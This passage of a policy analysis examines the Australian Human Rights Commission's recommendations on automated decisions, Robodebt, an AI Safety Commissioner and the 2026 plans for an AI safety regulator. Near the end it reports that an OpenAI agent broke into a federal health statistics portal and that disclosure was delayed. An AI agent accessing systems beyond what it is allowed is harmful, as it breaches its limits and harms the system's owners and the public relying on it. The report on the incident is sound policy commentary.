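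The woman could already go to a tribunal, so Recommendation 8 would help only people affected by decisions that tribunals could not already review. The recommendation is also a limited safeguard against a system that repeats a mistake thousands of times. Tribunal members ruled against Robodebt's income averaging from 2017, but the department kept using it. For the bank, the Commission recommended only guidance and incentives for human review.

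### From proposals to recommendations

The other proposals were mainly about finding and buying systems. Proposal 17 was to review the Government's existing uses of AI. Microsoft warned that this would be a major undertaking and preferred building up agencies' expertise. The Commission kept the idea as a public audit by an independent expert body, and extended it to contractors and government-owned businesses that make decisions for the Government.

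Proposal 18 would have required AI systems bought by the Government to include human rights protections. The Final Report suggested requiring suppliers to complete an impact assessment. Proposal 14 was to create a tool to help organisations carry out these assessments. The Commission decided that the assessments should be voluntary for business, with a public register of those completed.

Proposal 3 was for an Australian Law Reform Commission inquiry into accountability for AI-informed decisions. The Final Report did not include this proposal and recommended specific laws instead. This was quicker than an inquiry, but it left some difficult drafting undone.

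| Discussion Paper | Final Report | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3: law reform inquiry | None | Dropped |
| 5: telling people about AI | 3 and 10 | Kept; government must also explain how to challenge a decision |
| 6: checks before government deploys AI | 2 | Hardened into a statutory impact assessment; cost-benefit analysis dropped |
| 7: lay and technical explanations | 6 and 7 | Kept for government; guidance added for government and business |
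| 8: no unexplainable systems where rights are at stake | 5 and 13 | Kept for government; adverse inference for business |
| 9: research on explanations | 12 | Kept |
| 10: liability of the deployer | 11 | Kept, but moved to whoever is responsible for the decision |
| 14: impact assessment tool | 9 and 15 | Kept as voluntary for business; public register added |
| 17: review of government AI | 4 | Kept as an independent audit |
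| 18: procurement rules | 16 | Kept in more detail |
| Question B: presumption of unlawfulness | 13 | Dropped in favour of an adverse inference |
| Question C: access to technical information | 6 | Technical explanation on request, where a right to reasons exists |
| Question D: human intervention | 8 and 17 | Merits review added for government; guidance for business |

### What the public wanted

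The Commission also had Essential Media survey 1,058 Australian adults between 23 and 26 July 2020 about automated decisions by the Australian Government. According to Farthing and colleagues, 88% thought it important to receive reasons (67% "very important"), 87% to have a right of appeal (68%) and 85% to know that the decision was automated (59%).

These figures are less impressive than they look, because respondents could call a right important without giving anything up for it. The federal privacy regulator mentioned cost in its own survey of 2,866 adults earlier that year, and 82% still wanted a right to human review of AI decisions "even if this costs the organisation money". However, the organisation would be paying, not the respondents. The Commission's poll also covered only government decisions, so it is weak evidence for the rules on banks.

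### What had become law by December 2026

The push for legislation on automated government decisions came from the Royal Commission into Robodebt, which reported in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* summarises Recommendation 17.1 as a call for the Government to consider "a consistent legislative framework" for automation in government services. Under this recommendation, people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain their automated processes in plain language on their websites, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, the Royal Commission proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

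These ideas closely resemble the Human Rights Commission's recommendations on notice, technical explanations, review and an audit. But the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) presents its consultation as a response to the Robodebt Royal Commission. A scandal of that size would probably have led to similar proposals anyway, so it is hard to show that the Government adopted anything from the Human Rights Commission.

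Progress has been slow. Brookes reported in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform* that the Government agreed in 2023 to consider the framework. The department consulted from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, spoke with 46 stakeholders and received more than 40 submissions. In July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission reported, the Government listed an automated decision-making framework among its AI safety priorities (Carolino, 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*). The Attorney-General was to lead its development.

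Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Parliament, the bill would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and would generally bar them from automating discretionary judgements. The bill is closer to the Commission's recommendations than anything the Government has enacted, but private members' bills seldom pass.

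Meanwhile, the Government has automated more decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in November 2025 the Government made it mandatory to use a tool that classifies older people's needs for aged care funding. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the result, and the health department received 834 requests for internal review. A bill to let assessors override the tool had passed the Senate but not the lower house. The Government also proposed letting computers make "evaluative determinations", including discretionary ones, in the National Disability Insurance Scheme. Santow objected that this would make automated decisions harder to review.

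Nobody outside government has a full picture of its automated decision systems. In January 2026 the federal information regulator published a study of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed doing so, and none published a policy on it, iTnews reported. The audit in Recommendation 4 would have provided the missing information.

Parliament has gone further on transparency in privacy law, adding a disclosure duty to the Privacy Act in 2024. The duty starts on 10 December 2026 and covers both federal agencies and companies. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, explains that it applies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, a decision that could significantly affect someone. The duty still applies if a human reviews the output. In this respect it is as broad as Proposal 5, although the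 duty came out of the Government's own review of the Privacy Act.

The new duty gives people much less than Proposal 5, which would have required the bank to tell the man that it had used AI in his case. The duty requires only a general statement in a privacy policy, which he may never read. The 2024 amendments also give him no right to know why the model rejected him. In August 2026 the Government released draft legislation that would apply a "fair and reasonable test" to companies' use of personal information, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026). That might limit the data a bank can feed into its model.

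## The AI Safety Commissioner and national leadership

Rules on notice, explanations and impact assessments work only if regulators understand the systems involved. The Commission proposed an AI Safety Commissioner in Proposal 19 to provide that understanding. This would be an independent statutory office. Parliament would create it and define its job in legislation, so a minister could not abolish it alone.

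The idea goes back to the Issues Paper, in which the Commission asked whether Australia needed a central organisation to promote responsible innovation. In January 2019 the Commission and the World Economic Forum devoted the White Paper to this question, giving the body the working title "Responsible Innovation Organisation". A symposium on 6 March 2019 did not settle the body's purpose. Farthing and colleagues report three opinions from the symposium: that the body should promote innovation, that this would conflict with protecting human rights, and that one body could do both.

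By December the Commission had replaced "innovation" with "safety" in the office's title. Under Proposal 19, the office would focus on "preventing individual and community harm" and on protecting and promoting human rights. The Commission was thinking of ordinary harm, such as a faulty system cutting off someone's welfare payment, whereas people in 2026 often use "AI safety" to mean stopping advanced models from deceiving their developers or escaping their control.

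The new title also resembled that of the eSafety Commissioner, an office Parliament created in 2015 to protect children online. The resemblance is a little misleading, because the eSafety Commissioner can order social media companies to remove abusive material, whereas the AI Safety Commissioner would mainly have advised and trained others.

### From Proposal 19 to Recommendations 22 and 23

In the Final Report, the Commission split the proposal into Recommendation 22, which covers what the office would do, and Recommendation 23, which covers how it would be set up.

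| Subject | Proposal 19 | Recommendations 22 and 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A "national leadership role" on AI, with a focus on harm and human rights | Promote safety and protect human rights; no mention of leadership |
| Regulators | Build the capacity of regulators "and others" | Build regulators' technical capacity in their own fields |
| Monitoring | Monitor the use of AI | Monitor and investigate "developments and trends", especially where human rights are at risk |
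| Policy | Be a source of expertise | Give policy makers independent expertise on AI and human rights |
| Guidance | Not mentioned | Advise government and business on complying with law and ethical requirements |
| Independence | In structure, operations and legislative mandate | The same, but an existing body may house the office |
| Money | Adequate, and wholly or mainly from the Government | The same |
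| Expertise | Diverse | Diverse, with an AI advisory council |
| Vulnerable people | Not mentioned | Take account of how AI affects them |
| Priorities | The office decides its own | Not mentioned |

Most of the changes are additions, but the office lost its leadership role and the express right to choose its own priorities. An office with an independent mandate could probably choose them anyway, but an express clause would have made it harder for a minister to steer it away from an awkward subject such as welfare debts.

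Guidance is the most practical thing the office would add. The Discussion Paper lists seven tasks from its chapters on AI decisions that would suit the office, including the audit of government systems, guidance on giving reasons for decisions, and the impact assessment tool for business. The software company SAS told the Commission that people in technology wanted "clear and simple guidance" on their legal obligations, and KPMG suggested an AI curriculum for government officials.

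The advisory council is less convincing. The Commission suggested ten possible members, all public bodies or officials, including the competition, privacy and online safety regulators, the Chief Scientist and the national statistician. The list was only a suggestion, but it contained no consumer group, union or disability organisation, even though the Commission described civil society's wish for a say in AI law and policy as a strong theme of the consultation.

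The Commission took no position on whether the office should stand alone. It offered two models. The eSafety Commissioner has its own legislation, although the communications regulator employs its staff, while the National Children's Commissioner works inside the Human Rights Commission. The Commonwealth Bank and others preferred to use an existing body. The Commission, itself one of the candidates, wanted the Attorney-General's Department to consult on the choice. Responsible Technology Australia, an advocacy group, suggested funding the office through a levy on industry. The Commission wanted the Government to provide the core funding, but was open to some income from industry or the community, with protections against commercial pressure.

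### How the office would help a regulator

Farthing and colleagues use bank lending as an example. Banks have always assessed whether applicants are likely to repay a loan, and lending rules still apply when a bank uses AI to do it. But a regulator used to reading loan officers' files may not know what to look for in a machine learning model. The AI Safety Commissioner would train the regulator's staff in how banks use AI and in the usual life cycle of an AI system, so they could tell where problems were most likely to arise.

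Suppose a bank's model keeps approving loans that customers cannot afford. The cause might be old training data, a test that left out casual workers, or a failure to check the model again after interest rates rose. The AI Safety Commissioner could help the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which enforces consumer credit law, find the cause. ASIC would still decide whether the bank had broken the law and whether to take it to court.

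The federal privacy regulator favoured this idea. It told the Commission that regulators needed more technical expertise to enforce the law as AI spread, and that a central body could provide it. It saw merit in the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a model. But that centre was an advisory body inside a government department, so it was a better model for the proposed commissioner's advisory role than for its independence.

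### Whether the office should promote innovation

The disagreement at the symposium continued in the submissions. The Australian Council of Trade Unions, the Commonwealth Bank, and an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander legal service in Queensland wanted the office to concentrate on human rights. The unions stressed that this included economic and social rights, not only privacy. In their responses to the White Paper, the Allens Hub and two groups of academics saw a tension between protecting rights and promoting innovation. KPMG and the University of Technology Sydney also favoured a focus on human rights, but saw no problem with a government body doing both. Microsoft and Digital Industry Group Inc, whose members include Google and Facebook, warned against stifling innovation.

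The Commission decided that the office should not promote the economic benefits of AI. It accepted that innovation was important, but pointed out that many companies already had a commercial interest in promoting it, while far fewer bodies protected human rights. It added that protecting human rights well would help innovation, because stable rules encourage investment.

The point about commercial interests is much stronger than the claim about investment. An office that had to both attract AI companies and look for the harm they caused would be tempted to treat a large investor leniently. Clear rules can reassure investors, but strict ones can raise costs, and the Commission cited no evidence when it made the claim about investment.

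### Whether it should be a regulator

The Commission wanted the AI Safety Commissioner to support existing regulators rather than become one. This followed from its view that the law should regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself. Digital Industry Group Inc was also wary of a new AI regulator, arguing that most problems came from how people applied AI in a particular sector. Access Now and the Commonwealth Bank were cautious about having a single regulator for every use of AI.

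The NSW Bar Association thought a statutory office should possibly have enforcement powers. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties wanted the office to audit systems for bias and be able to ban them or fine the people responsible.

The Commission's approach of supporting regulators makes sense for banks, because ASIC knows lending law and can already go to court. It is less reassuring for government, because the department behind Robodebt continued the scheme despite tribunal rulings and might well have ignored an adviser too. The approach also does nothing about problems that no regulator has authority over.

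### Whether it should inspect algorithms

Some respondents wanted the office to inspect AI systems, because the public often cannot tell how governments and companies use algorithms. Digital Industry Group Inc objected that close monitoring could lead to the publication of commercially sensitive information. It said companies might then invest less in Australia, leaving Australians with fewer and worse AI products.

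The Commission sided with those who wanted inspections. It recommended giving the office powers to investigate or audit AI systems, including their algorithms, "in some circumstances", and expected it to use them sparingly. It noted that the UK's privacy regulator already had such a power and, in a footnote, cited ASIC's powers to demand information. These precedents largely answer the objection about secrecy, because a regulator can read a confidential document without publishing it, and Parliament can make it an offence for staff to disclose what they learn.

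A bigger problem is that Recommendation 22 mentions investigating only "developments and trends", which an office could do by reading research papers. The audit power appears only in the discussion that follows, so a government could fully carry out the recommendation without giving the office the right to see a company's model. Even with that right, the office would have to pass its findings to a regulator that could act on them.

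### The national strategy

The Commission expected leadership to come from more than one office. In Proposal 1, it called for a National Strategy on New and Emerging Technologies to promote responsible innovation and protect human rights. The strategy would also fund leadership on AI, support a mix of legislation and self-regulation, and pay for education and training.

In Recommendation 1, the Commission dropped its earlier call for a separate strategy and asked the Government to build responsible innovation and human rights into the Digital Australia Strategy, which was already in preparation. This was more realistic, but it made the recommendation depend on a plan the Commission did not control. The privacy regulator suggested that an existing agency could lead the work with a technical body such as Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO.

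### The Government's response

The Government does not seem to have responded formally to the Final Report. The Commission's legislation requires the Attorney-General to table its reports in Parliament, but does not require the Government to answer them. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Technology* (2026), a fact sheet on recent policy, calls on the Government to implement the report's recommendations and mentions no response. This is only indirect evidence, though the fact sheet would probably have mentioned a formal response if there had been one. The Government did respond formally to a Senate committee's report on adopting AI, and wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks.

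Lorraine Finlay, Santow's successor as Human Rights Commissioner, renewed the call for the office in 2023, after ChatGPT made generative AI popular. According to MLex's *Generative AI prompts Australian human-rights commissioner to renew demands for regulator*, she wanted an AI safety commissioner to "regulate the technology's use" as well as provide guidance. If that account is accurate, she wanted a stronger office than the one in the Final Report.

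The Government consulted on an AI Act with mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses, but moved away from it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), which relies mainly on existing law. Under the plan's safety section, *Keep Australians safe*, agencies and regulators remain responsible for AI harms in their own fields, with support from a new AI Safety Institute. The Commission had recommended a very similar division of labour.

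### The AI Safety Institute

Australia's AI Safety Institute does several of the jobs in Recommendation 22. It says it helps regulators respond to emerging risks and monitors the effects of AI on families, communities and businesses. Ayres, the industry minister, said it would also advise on where legislation might need updating. The Institute has technical specialists who analyse and test new models, which the Commission had not explicitly asked for but regulators would probably find useful.

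But the Institute lacks the independence the Commission wanted. It is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and no Act of Parliament sets out its functions, so a minister could redirect or close it without a vote. The Government has promised that the Institute's advice to regulators will be independent, but its staff work for a department that also tries to build up Australia's AI industry. The Commission had wanted to keep the AI Safety Commissioner away from this combination of safety advice and industry promotion.

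The Institute's powers are also limited. It works with leading AI companies under memorandums of understanding, which depend on the companies' cooperation. Ayres promised that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", but enforcement remains with the regulators. The National AI Centre, rather than the Institute itself, turns the Institute's findings into practical guidance for business.

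The Institute's focus only partly overlaps with the Commission's. It pays special attention to the most advanced models and to AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. The legal scholar Weatherall (2026) reports in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* that the Institute's head, the philosopher Kate Conroy, also plans to work on immediate harms, with attention to the most marginalised people. This work would be in the spirit of Recommendation 23, but it depends on her plans rather than on a legal duty.

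The Institute may not have enough money to do both. Weatherall puts its budget at A$29.4 million over four years, or about A$7.4 million a year. Singapore's institute gets around A$11 million a year. The Commission had asked for "adequate" resources without naming a figure, so it is impossible to say whether the office it proposed would have been better funded.

In its 2026 fact sheet, the Australian Human Rights Commission still wanted an "AI Commissioner", but conceded that the Institute might provide one "to some extent". It also still wanted a national strategy on emerging technologies. The National AI Plan covers only AI, and by then the Commission was also worried about neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or influence brain activity.

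### The planned regulator

In July 2026 the Government changed direction. *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton) announced Australian Standards for AI. A new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would draft them, and the Government planned to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The next day, Finlay (2026) welcomed both the office and the standards in *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia's AI Future*. But she thought the discussion focused too much on economic growth and strategic advantage, and wanted human rights to be a "central and express part" of the agenda.

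An OpenAI agent broke into a federal health website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, on 18 June, but OpenAI did not tell the Government until September. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response, but it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. The case exposed a weakness in the Commission's argument against a dedicated regulator. Nobody had used AI to make a decision about a person, so there was no regulator like ASIC for an adviser to help.

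A parliamentary committee quickly proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), it would enforce the new standards on every company that wanted to operate frontier AI (the most advanced kind) in Australia. Companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents such as a model acting against its developers' intentions.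 Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that companies would also have to allow independent evaluations of their models. The Government had not yet said how large the penalties would be.

The planned regulator would have the enforcement powers that interested the NSW Bar Association in 2020. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026), one of the five groups behind the joint submission on the Discussion Paper, had also asked in June for an independent regulator, which it called an "Australian AI Safety Commission". But the Government's plan covers a much narrower set of systems than the Human Rights Commission had in mind. A bank's loan-scoring model is unlikely to count as frontier AI, and Robodebt would not have. People harmed by such systems would still depend on existing regulators and any help the Institute could give.
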